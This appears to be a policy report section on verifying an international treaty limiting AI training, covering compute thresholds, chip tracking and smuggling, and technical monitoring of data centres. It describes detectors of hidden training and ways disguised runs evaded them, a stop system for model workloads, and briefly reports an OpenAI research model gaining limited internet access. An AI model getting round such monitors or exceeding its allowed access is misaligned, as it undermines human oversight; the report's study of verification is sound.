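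### Washington's two attempts

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, came closer to the MIRI design than any rule now in force. It required developers to report planned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It also required owners to report the location and capacity of any cluster able to perform 10²⁰ operations per second, creating a kind of compute registry. That threshold is about 100,000 H100s, while the MIRI draft would start at 16.

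The US reporting requirement for AI developers never became a working system. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting the reports every quarter, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the underlying executive order on 20 January 2025. The order had lasted less than 15 months and left no quarterly reports to study.

The second attempt began in June 2026 with an order for voluntary testing before release. Lawfare reported that month that industry figures had feared a voluntary review would turn into a licensing requirement. The White House called off a signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, and twelve days later the president signed a version that cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30.

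The fear proved reasonable. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The same day, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the scheme a de facto system of involuntary preapproval. By October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* described it in similar words, although the order itself disclaims any licensing requirement.

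Few people know what the rules are. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration was still refusing to release information in November. In June, a commentary quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*, on the forum LessWrong, objected that the details were classified and that most laboratory staff have no security clearance, which would mean that many of the people whose work the rules govern are not allowed to read them.

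### How far can anyone trust a reported FLOP count?

The European, Californian and Korean thresholds all depend on a number that the developer works out for itself. The usual method is a multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve. If a company trains a model on 50,000 H100s for 60 days at 40% utilisation, the total is about 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and SB 53 applies. At 35% utilisation, the total is 9.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the law's threshold. An observer outside the site would see the same building, chips and training time in both cases. Another common way to estimate the total is to multiply the number of parameters in the model by the number of text fragments it trained on, and by six. Leading companies tend to keep both figures secret.

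On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ operations to train. He also wrote that public estimates had typically been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong user called this bad news for international agreements that rely on compute, and noted a clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training. Another user replied that the largest models could still have used more, because the claim covers only "most" of them.

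That reply matters in California. A single model above 10²⁶ makes its developer a frontier developer, but the duty to publish a transparency report applies only to models that are themselves above the line. If Kaplan is right, several of the year's leading models may have reached the public without triggering it. Europe's threshold, ten times lower, would catch any that used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. (How fast better algorithms will erode any fixed threshold is a separate problem.)

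The outside estimates were too high, so a foreign government relying on them could have accused Anthropic of crossing a limit that it had respected. False alarms like this can wreck an agreement about as easily as missed violations can. The error would matter less under a treaty with a much lower limit. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP used fifty times the MIRI draft's limit, so an estimate that was off by a factor of three would still show a violation. But these estimates were of products on public sale, from a company that writes a good deal about its work, and outsiders might have nothing to base an estimate on if a training run were secret.

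Kaplan's correction is also a self-report. The outsiders best placed to question it have just learned that their methods produce estimates that are too high, and they would need Anthropic's training logs to do better. California's legislators seem to have anticipated this problem. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* records that they told the department to aim for definitions that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer", a standard that a FLOP count does not meet today.

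Kaplan's article was a response to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to set limits by pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower loss generally means a stronger model. A verifier could measure it on a finished model without reconstructing months of computation, but would still have to know that the company had handed over its strongest model. Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what a model gains in the second stage, reinforcement learning, where it learns skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

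Voluntary access goes further than any of the statutes, but secrecy has limited what can be published. Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators in and has published figures on how it divides its compute, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. An early result of high access is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and did. Readers who trust METR can learn a lot from the assessment, but a government that does not trust it has only an American organisation's conclusions about an American company.

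### What did the shutdowns of 2026 prove?

A treaty also needs some way to stop a forbidden activity. Two events in 2026 show that stopping things can be quick.

The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models is the stronger example, because a government acted against a company's interests. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model, three days earlier. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Americans also lost access, presumably because a public service cannot easily check every customer's nationality. Both models returned on 1 July. The US government thus showed that it could take a flagship product off the market within days, using existing powers.

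The order only cut off access to the models. Anthropic must still have held them, because it restored access 19 days later, and it had finished training them long before the order. Nobody had to detect the models, because Anthropic had announced the launch itself. The method also works only when a company keeps its model on its own servers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy them, and an order to the developer cannot recover the copies. A treaty body trying to stop a hidden training run in another country would have none of these advantages.

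The motive was unclear too. The Foundation for American Innovation attributes the measure to security fears. Comments in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggest that the administration may have been continuing a feud with Anthropic over military use of its models, and call the result an arbitrary licensing system applied after the fact. Foreign governments cannot tell which account is right. If the second is, they saw a government punish a domestic critic, which is no evidence of whether it would restrain a favoured company to comply with a treaty.

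The other example comes from a private company. OpenAI has built a central system that tracks model workloads across its research infrastructure and, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*, halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. If the system itself fails, the models also stop. It is well engineered, and a treaty could use something like it. An agreement is unlikely to need a faster switch, since 100,000 H100s at full speed perform 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 35 seconds, about a third of the threshold at which the MIRI draft begins to require notice.

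The response time is measured from the decision to act, however, and everything before that takes much longer. In the Hugging Face case, the victim noticed and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own test. If the same 100,000 chips ran for a month before anyone noticed, they would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations. The description also covers inference (running models), including the output that models generate during reinforcement learning. It does not mention pretraining, which might account for most of the FLOP that a treaty forbids. OpenAI also decides which workloads to connect and when to stop them, so an outside verifier would first have to establish that no workload was missing.

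OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The pause shows that a leading developer can halt its most valuable work for eleven days and then resume. But OpenAI chose the dates itself, and a rival government would want to know what would have happened if the company had preferred to continue.

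### Rules that can vanish or stay secret

Executive Order 14110 is a poor demonstration that an AI treaty could be verified, because it ended before it had produced any evidence to study. It would be unfair to dismiss a national rule only because it might not last, since any country can repeal its laws and most treaties let a party withdraw. A short-lived rule could still teach other governments a great deal if it left published evidence. If the US government had collected four quarters of cluster reports and published the error rates, a foreign ministry could study them today, even though the order has ended.

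One president created the US reporting duty by executive order, and the next removed it on his first day in office. A government weighing a treaty with the United States would reasonably ask for something harder to undo, such as a statute. The EU's AI Act is harder to repeal, because that would require the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

Secrecy is the more serious defect. The American framework hides its rules as well as its tests. There are sound reasons to hide some details, such as the exact tests for dangerous hacking skills, since a developer could train a model to pass them. But an outsider who does not know which models the framework covers cannot tell whether the government has reviewed all of them. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes the approach as a series of interventions in particular companies without clear rules, and other countries must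 find this hard to distinguish from industrial policy. The United States could give China a partial demonstration by showing it the details privately, but China would still have to trust that the document it saw was the one in use.

Publishing the threshold, the number of models reviewed and the number held back would do little harm to security. California's law missed the most important AI incident of the year, but a state official said so at a public hearing, and anyone can read what was said. That hearing gives foreign governments better evidence that an American regulator would report bad news about an American company than anything the federal framework has produced.

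## How well can a government keep track of AI chips?

AI chips should be easier for governments to track than training runs, because chips are physical objects that are made, sold and installed, while a training run's FLOP total exists only in the developer's records. The United States has had a reason to track chips since October 2022, when it began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence" that anyone was smuggling the company's chips there, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. By 3 December 2026 he had changed his mind and told a Senate committee he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Mollman (2026), *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

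### From the factory to the scrapyard

TSMC, the contract manufacturer that makes most of the world's leading AI chips, makes the H100 in Taiwan. It knows how many silicon wafers it processed and how many working chips came out of them. A packaging plant then joins each H100 chip to five stacks of high-speed memory, nearly all of which comes from three companies. If the memory makers delivered five million stacks for H100s, nobody can have finished more than a million H100s, whatever the packaging plant's records show. An official with access to both the memory makers' and the packaging plant's records could check one against the other.

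Nvidia gives each finished chip a serial number. Server makers such as Dell and Super Micro mount the chips, often eight to a machine, and record which chip went into which server. Up to this point, a fairly small number of large companies, mostly in the United States and countries friendly to it, hold all the records. A registry of new chips could start with these records and be close to complete.

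After the first sale, records of the chips are spread among different parties. The seller has the buyer's name and a delivery address. Customs officers typically record a shipment's value and tariff class, but not the serial numbers inside. If the buyer resells the servers, a contract or an export licence may be the only thing that obliges it to tell anyone. After a second resale, whoever has a machine may be the only one who knows where it is.

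Data centre operators keep the best records, because they have to power, cool and repair the machines. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that cloud providers' logs cover only their own customers, not companies that run computers on their own premises. Repairs also complicate an inventory, since a failed chip goes back to the maker and its replacement has a different serial number. At the end of a chip's life, a recycler may certify that it destroyed the chip, and officials then have to decide how much to trust the recycler.

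A new registry would also have to account for chips already sold, and no public list shows where they are. Even the total is uncertain, because Nvidia does not consistently break down its sales by chip. The research group Epoch AI therefore estimates those sales from the company's revenue and prices. Its estimates imply that the world had roughly 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

This gap becomes less serious as sales grow, at least as a share of the total. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, chips sold before a registry opened would account for 40% of all the computing power ever sold after one year, 16% after two and about 6% after three. But the old chips would still work, and 6% of a very large total is a lot of unregistered hardware.

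*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends locating chips at one point in time, either through declarations and inspections or at the factory, and then monitoring them continuously. It favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because so few companies make the chips. That reasoning is strong for chips that have not yet left the factory, but a government would still have to search for the millions already sold.

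### Counting chips and timing their replies

Inspectors can locate chips by visiting a data centre and comparing the serial numbers in the racks with a declared list. They can check a random sample instead of every chip. Suppose a company declares 20,000 chips and 200 of them are missing. An inspector who picks 300 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips has about a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is missing, because the chance that all 300 are present is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Cameras can help show that the chips stay in place between visits.

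The calculation holds only if the inspector chooses which serial numbers to check, arrives before anyone can rearrange the hardware, and can confirm that the chip in the rack is the one on the list. Even then, the inspection can only test whether the declared entries are correct, so it would not detect chips left off the list.

The other method needs no visit. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key, a secret code stored in its hardware, and sends it back. The server checks the signature against a matching public key, which shows that the reply came from a holder of that chip's key, and that nobody prepared it in advance. The delay then limits how far away the chip can be, since the signal had to travel there and back:

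maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 km per second. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km from the server. Cables take detours and network equipment adds delays, so the chip is probably much closer. These errors all push in the same direction, because a chip can answer late but cannot answer early. (Radio signals through air travel about half as fast again as light in fibre. A verifier who wants a limit that nobody can beat should use 300,000 km per second, which gives 1,500 km.)

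Whether locating a chip to within 1,000 km is good enough depends on how far the chip is supposed to be from China. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be on the Chinese mainland, which is much further than 1,000 km away. For a chip in Taiwan, the method may be useless, because the mainland is about 130 km away at the nearest point. A signal in fibre makes that round trip in 1.3 milliseconds, and ordinary network delays could easily be longer than that.

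MIRI's researchers identify the private key as the main weakness. Anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location, so the chip has to resist tampering. The method may reveal only a chip's general whereabouts, which a government might accept even if it would never admit foreign inspectors to a building.

A good reply also doesn't show the verifier what the chip is computing, or for whom. For example, a Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, which American rules generally permit with some restrictions on users and purposes. A missing reply is harder to interpret. The chip may be broken, switched off, packed in a crate, running on a military network with no outside connection, or somewhere it should not be, so someone eventually has to visit to find out.

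### How many chips went missing?

American export controls are the closest thing to a real-world test of chip tracking, but they are a system for licensing sales. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the controls do not themselves provide a way to check what happens to a chip after it is sold. The smuggling record therefore mostly shows how many chips are diverted when a government relies on paperwork, sellers' checks and criminal investigations.

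Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the fullest public estimate, puts the total number of AI chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI compute, and roughly as much as the American company xAI had at the time.

Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It first added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000. The result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumed about a quarter, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate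 fraud, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. For the same known cases, a 10% share would give a total eight times as large as an 80% share.

The second calculation started from the Chinese market, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell, then added an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, most selling between 204 and 12,000 chips each. The middle of those ranges, about 75 dealers with 1,560 chips each, gives about 118,000 chips before the allowance. Across both years, this method gave a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

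An earlier estimate for 2024 alone, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), had a median of 140,000 chips and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's figure for that year is close, at 169,000, but Epoch AI took much of its market model from CNAS, so the agreement is weaker support than it seems.

Trade statistics provide a check that relies less on guesses about dealers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Such differences can have innocent causes, such as goods passing through a third port, but a gap of $3.2 billion is large, and the figures are public. A treaty body could make the same comparison to look for undeclared chips, although it would work less well once both customs services knew what the inspectors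 were looking for.

The prosecutions vary widely in scale. The National (2025) describes an indictment of four people over about 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* recounts that in March 2026 American authorities arrested a co-founder of Super Micro and two colleagues, accusing them of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion and deceiving auditors. Another three people were arrested that month over an order for 750 servers worth about $170 million. The Super Micro charges have not been proven, and Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers to China. If the charges are true, the largest known leak began inside a server maker, at a stage where records should be at their most reliable.

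A registry would let a government compare a list of chips with a count. The closest example is the case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Press reports cited by Epoch AI say the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025. Nvidia took inventory at Megaspeed's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000. That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for, though Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang told the Senate that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia was still investigating. The count gave cause for alarm, but a year later the public still did not know where the chips were.

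Enforcement also looks unreliable. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), lawmakers cite reports that a Commerce Department investigation of Megaspeed moved to the Justice Department and then changed course after Nvidia contacted Commerce officials. Even if the allegation proves unfounded, a foreign government would want to know whether the biggest chip seller can influence an inquiry into one of its biggest customers.

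The width of Epoch AI's range matters more than its midpoint. The US government wrote the rules and has legal power over Nvidia, yet after more than three years outside experts could not estimate the loss to within a factor of five. American intelligence agencies may know more, but a foreign government could not rely on information they don't share. For a treaty, the absolute size of the loss matters more than its share of the world's chips. A loss of 660,000 H100-equivalents was only about 3% of the world's total, but it is far more than a forbidden training run would need.

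A treaty would make some of this easier. China had no duty to stop the imports, but as a party to a treaty it would have to register the chips and police its own dealers. That would help a great deal against private smugglers, but not against a government that wanted its own hidden stock of chips.

### New rules and new software

Congress may soon require better tracking. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The bill would make exporters fit advanced AI chips with some means of verifying their location. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The department could choose on-site audits, signals from the chip or some other mechanism.

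Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the Act requires only "periodic" audits, when inspectors need to arrive at random or at very short notice. Rehman admits to having no legal experience but is right about this, because the 95% chance in the earlier example no longer holds if the owner knows the date of the visit.

The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. The Act was one of three candidates in November. If it was still one of the three, it could become law within weeks.

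People disagree, even within the industry, about whether the technology is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could do it. They did not put this in writing. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says prototypes already run on H100s. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reports that two people told Reuters that Alphabet, Google's parent company, uses something similar to track its own AI chips. This evidence suggests that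 the problem of locating a cooperative owner's chips is solved or nearly solved, but nobody has published a test against a government that wants to mislead the verifier.

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. The data could indicate which country a chip is in. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had deployed the software to help detect and prevent smuggling, but that no company could stop smuggling alone. The software is useful only if chip owners are willing to run it.

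The Commerce Department's rules now allow more chip sales to China. Since January 2026 it has considered licences case by case for chips up to the performance of Nvidia's H200. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (IFP, 2026) estimates that this rule could allow exports of up to a million chips. The chips travel from Taiwan to the United States for a security review and a 25% tariff before they go on to China, which in principle lets American officials record every serial number. But in a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), senior Democrats allege that the department approved some Chinese buyers with no physical presence at their listed addresses. If so, accurate serial numbers would do little to help officials check on those buyers' chips, because there would be nobody to visit at the listed addresses.

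In its August report, IFP recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, keep track of sales of American chips. This would fill much of the gap in records between the factory and the data centre, and a treaty would need the same records. However, IFP lists the measure among ways to extend the American lead over China, and lists its proposals for cooperating with China separately.

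The Chip Security Act, the most advanced tracking bill now before Congress, also focuses on chips abroad. As Rehman quotes it, the requirement applies to chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. It does not cover chips that stay in the United States, which are the ones China would most want to check. Other governments would therefore learn nothing from the law about how well the US government can keep count of those chips.

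### Could the same tracker reassure China?

The clearest evidence of how a country that imports chips sees tracking comes from China's response to Nvidia's H20 in July 2025. Nvidia had designed the chip to fit within earlier American export limits, but Washington restricted it in April 2025, then relented in July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, meaning hidden ways for an outsider to reach or control the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and American experts' claims that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was already mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors allowing remote access or control, and a few days later it publicly rejected kill switches too.

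The regulator published no technical evidence for the allegation. China also had commercial reasons to discourage purchases, since it wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and Epoch AI notes that China later restricted H20 imports itself. The summons may have been partly a bargaining move. Even so, it is one of the few recorded reactions by a rival to an American plan for monitoring chips, and the plan made China more suspicious before anyone had carried it out.

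Statements by American politicians gave that suspicion some basis. Reuters reported in May 2025 that Foster also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. In November 2026 he said he would propose licences to operate advanced chips, and that a chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect. An early draft of the Chip Security Act did not require kill switches and prohibited features that would weaken cybersecurity, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Even so, a Chinese buyer could reasonably see a location check as a first step towards letting the United States switch the chips off.

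Export controls may still make a treaty easier to verify. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that they concentrate chips in fewer countries, which reduces the number of governments that have to take part. But they also give China a reason to build its own supply chain. Chips from Huawei and other Chinese designers would not appear in Nvidia's sales records, and even a good American registry would cover a shrinking share of the chips a treaty had to count.

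A tracker that both governments ran would answer some of these objections. The delay formula works no matter who owns the server. China could put a timing server in its Washington embassy, the United States could put one in its Beijing embassy, and each could check replies from the other's declared chips. Both could inspect the software, agree on how precisely it should locate a chip, and leave out any command that switches chips off. They could also exchange lists of serial numbers, with an equal right to visit and count each other's chips.

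Reciprocity still leaves the problem of who makes the chips. When the US government looks for smuggled H100s, an American company designed the hardware that signs the replies, and the smugglers have to defeat it. If China were checking H100s in Texas, the US government would have legal power over the company that designed that hardware. Chinese officials would have to consider whether Nvidia had kept copies of the keys, which would let another machine sign for a chip that had been moved. Americans would have the same worry about Huawei.

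Inspectors might get round this by attaching a small processor that both sides had examined, an approach that MIRI's researchers consider for chips already in use. They would need access to the racks to install it and to check later that nobody had tampered with it. Two governments could test whether they could tolerate this without first signing a treaty. Each could open one ordinary commercial data centre to the other, hand over the list of serial numbers, and let the visitors choose which 300 to see.

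## Can outsiders verify what AI chips are used for?

Suppose a treaty lets a company run an existing AI model for its customers but forbids it to train a larger one. Even a perfect count of the company's chips would not show whether it was complying, because the same chips can do both. The company's code and logs would reveal any forbidden training, but neither the company nor its government will want foreigners to read them.

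An outsider can try to check what a site's AI chips are used for by measuring its electricity use and network traffic, or by keeping a sealed record of the traffic and re-running a sample of the work. Security features in a chip can certify which software it is running. A company could also supply a mathematical proof that it followed the rules. Most experiments published so far concern measurement.

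### Power and network readings

Running a model, also called inference, consists of forward passes, which turn text into a prediction. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each of the model's internal numbers should change, and then an update, which changes them. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The update, which inference doesn't include, mainly moves data to and from memory, so the chip's power draw dips briefly.

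In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one chip. They fed its measurements to a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort things into categories, to tell training from inference and from other computing. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* did much the same with nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as temperature and memory use. Both improved on the 95% accuracy that Ansari reported in April for cooperative settings. Collecting the chip's own readings adds almost no overhead, but they pass through software that the owner controls, so a treaty would need extra hardware to protect them. An inspector can own a probe, but somebody has to install it and make sure that nobody interferes with it.

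The newest result, from 24 November, is Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026). Kimpson trained a detector only on work that the chip's owner had declared, and it raises an alarm when the chip does anything else. Inspectors therefore do not have to guess in advance how a cheat might disguise training. But an alarm shows only that the work was undeclared. The detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip ran undeclared programs unrelated to AI.

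Network traffic shows even more clearly whether chips are training a model or running one for customers (inference). A large training run uses many copies of a model, which have to share their proposed changes at every step, while copies that serve customers don't need to communicate with each other. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) measured about 1 GB per second between two machines during training and about 10 KB per second during inference. It also estimated that to train a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, each machine would have to send about 1.3 terabytes per step. If inspectors capped the connection at 1 MB per second, a single step would take more than two weeks. The cap would cause some trouble for honest owners, because generating images came close to the limit and loading a model onto the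 chips exceeded it.

One power meter for a whole building would be easier to install than thousands of probes. In a big training run, the chips work hard and then pause to exchange results about once a second, which gives the building's power draw a steady rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a method that follows this rhythm even when it drifts, using a meter that takes at least two readings a second. They tested it on simulated measurements because they had none from a real data centre.

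| Study | Who ran it | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* | MIRI and the University of Virginia | Nine types of Nvidia chip, up to eight chips at a time, 1,404 runs | 98.2% accuracy at recognising training |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Pivotal Research and Intelligence Security Laboratories | One H200, 17 AI models, 930 five-second recordings | 97% accuracy on models new to the classifier |
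| Kimpson | University of Melbourne | One H200, one small model, 23.4 hours of recordings | Flagged at least 99.9% of five-second stretches of training |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | A research programme, with a MIRI supervisor | Four A100s in two machines | About 100,000 times more traffic in training than in inference |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Universities of Melbourne and Oxford | Simulation only | Detected at least 96% of undisguised training, with 1% false alarms |

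In all five studies, the researchers also tried to cheat their own systems. The detectors caught most of the disguised training, but a few disguises got past some detectors more than half the time, though these usually made the training considerably slower or required considerably more computing power. Because the same people built the detector and chose the disguises, a state's engineers might find better ways to evade it.

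Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 20,000 chips would set off about 2,300 false alarms an hour, although a single event is too little to estimate the rate reliably. Inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips before acting on any of them, and nobody has measured how well that works in a real data centre.

Detectors can also fail when conditions change. Kimpson tried two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published on new recordings of a model reading customers' prompts, which is ordinary inference. One classifier labelled 2.4% of it as training, and the other labelled all of it that way. Kimpson's own detector avoids this problem by learning from the chip it will monitor, but it then depends on the quality of the first recording. In a rough check, a detector based on a few minutes of one day's work wrongly flagged 29% of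 the same kind of work on other days. With one faulty set-up, the detector raised no alarms on declared work but flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training. Inspectors could catch a fault like that by occasionally running known training and checking that the detector flags it.

The MIRI draft allows small training runs and bans large ones, so even a perfect detector of training could not show whether a run was legal without also measuring its size. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much computation an owner could hide at a given power reading. According to Kimpson, that limit becomes much tighter if the verifier can re-run the owner's declared work.

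### Recording the traffic and re-running a sample

To re-run a company's work without learning its secrets, a verifier needs a record that the company can keep private but cannot alter. A hash, which is a short string computed from a file, makes this possible. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the file or find a different file with the same hash. If the company hands over a hash today and produces the file next year, the verifier can confirm that it is the same file.

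The most detailed plan for using hashes in this way comes from Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft that MIRI published in 2026. It assumes the worst about both sides. The owner may be a government conspiring with all its companies to break the treaty, and the verifier may be a government trying to steal the owner's models. A customer's question would pass through the system like this:

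1. The question enters a group of servers over an optical cable, and the answer goes out over the same cable. A simple device called a network tap observes everything that passes.
2. The tap computes hashes of the traffic without interpreting any of it.
3. The hashes leave over a fibre that splits in two, so the owner and the foreign inspectors receive the same ones. The owner recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent out nothing else.
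4. The owner stores the traffic, along with a list of what each stretch of it contained.
5. Later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes at random. The owner feeds the matching traffic into an isolated set of computers inside the data centre, some of which the owner trusts and some of which the inspectors trust.
6. Each side's computers check that the traffic matches the hashes, then re-run the calculation with the declared model to see whether the same answer comes out. They also check the work against the treaty, for instance whether the model was on an approved list.
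7. If both sides' computers reach the same verdict, a short message goes out to both governments. The inspectors learn that the sample was in order, but they do not see the question, the answer or the model.

An owner that cannot produce the matching traffic fails the check. If the re-run gives a different answer, either the declaration was false or something malfunctioned, and the two sides investigate. If the two sides' computers disagree, no verdict is released outside the building, and the sides investigate that too.

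As with serial numbers, inspectors only need to check a random sample. If one job in a thousand broke the rules, re-running 3,000 random jobs would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. A government that cheats secretly has to avoid being caught every time, so Cankaya thinks several imperfect checks together can deter it.

A secret training run might send nothing over the tapped cable while it was under way, but the owner would eventually want to take the new model out of the building, or use it there and send out its answers. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, aim to make it infeasible to smuggle the model or its answers out through the tapped cable. An undeclared model's answers would not match those from a re-run of the declared model.

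Inspectors could also make the owner erase the machines' memory and prove it, which would destroy any hidden model stored there. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* estimates that this would take about 24 hours for a GB200, one of Nvidia's more recent systems, because disks are slow to overwrite. Without the disks, wiping one of its compute trays would take about 43 minutes. A weekly wipe would take up a seventh of the machine's working time with the disks, or less than half a percent without them. Cankaya wants the whole verification system to add less than 10% to the cost of the hardware, and ideally less than 1%. A full weekly wipe would be hard to fit within that limit, so inspectors might have to check the disks some other way.

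In Cankaya's design, each side trusts only its own computers, so the two sides don't need a chip they both trust. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rival states could trust, and according to Cankaya they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The parts that both sides must inspect in this design are passive, such as a splitter made by fusing two glass fibres together. Neither side has to worry that Nvidia or Huawei might have kept copies of a chip's keys. The design requires constant physical security, with cameras or guards watching who enters the data centre and what equipment they touch.

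Re-running a calculation to check it also works only if the same calculation gives the same result each time. Chips round off after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can produce a slightly different total, and an honest owner could fail the check. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) showed that software can predict and reproduce these rounding differences exactly, which removes one of the main objections to the method.

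The taps themselves need more work. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* leaves open whether manufacturers could make enough secure taps, with enough capacity, in a realistic time. The plan to tap only the cables that link servers to the outside helps, since the connections between chips carry far more data. Cankaya hopes to install the system in weeks or months with existing parts, but nobody has built it yet, and Cankaya invites engineers to find mistakes in the draft.

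### Certificates from chips and proofs from mathematics

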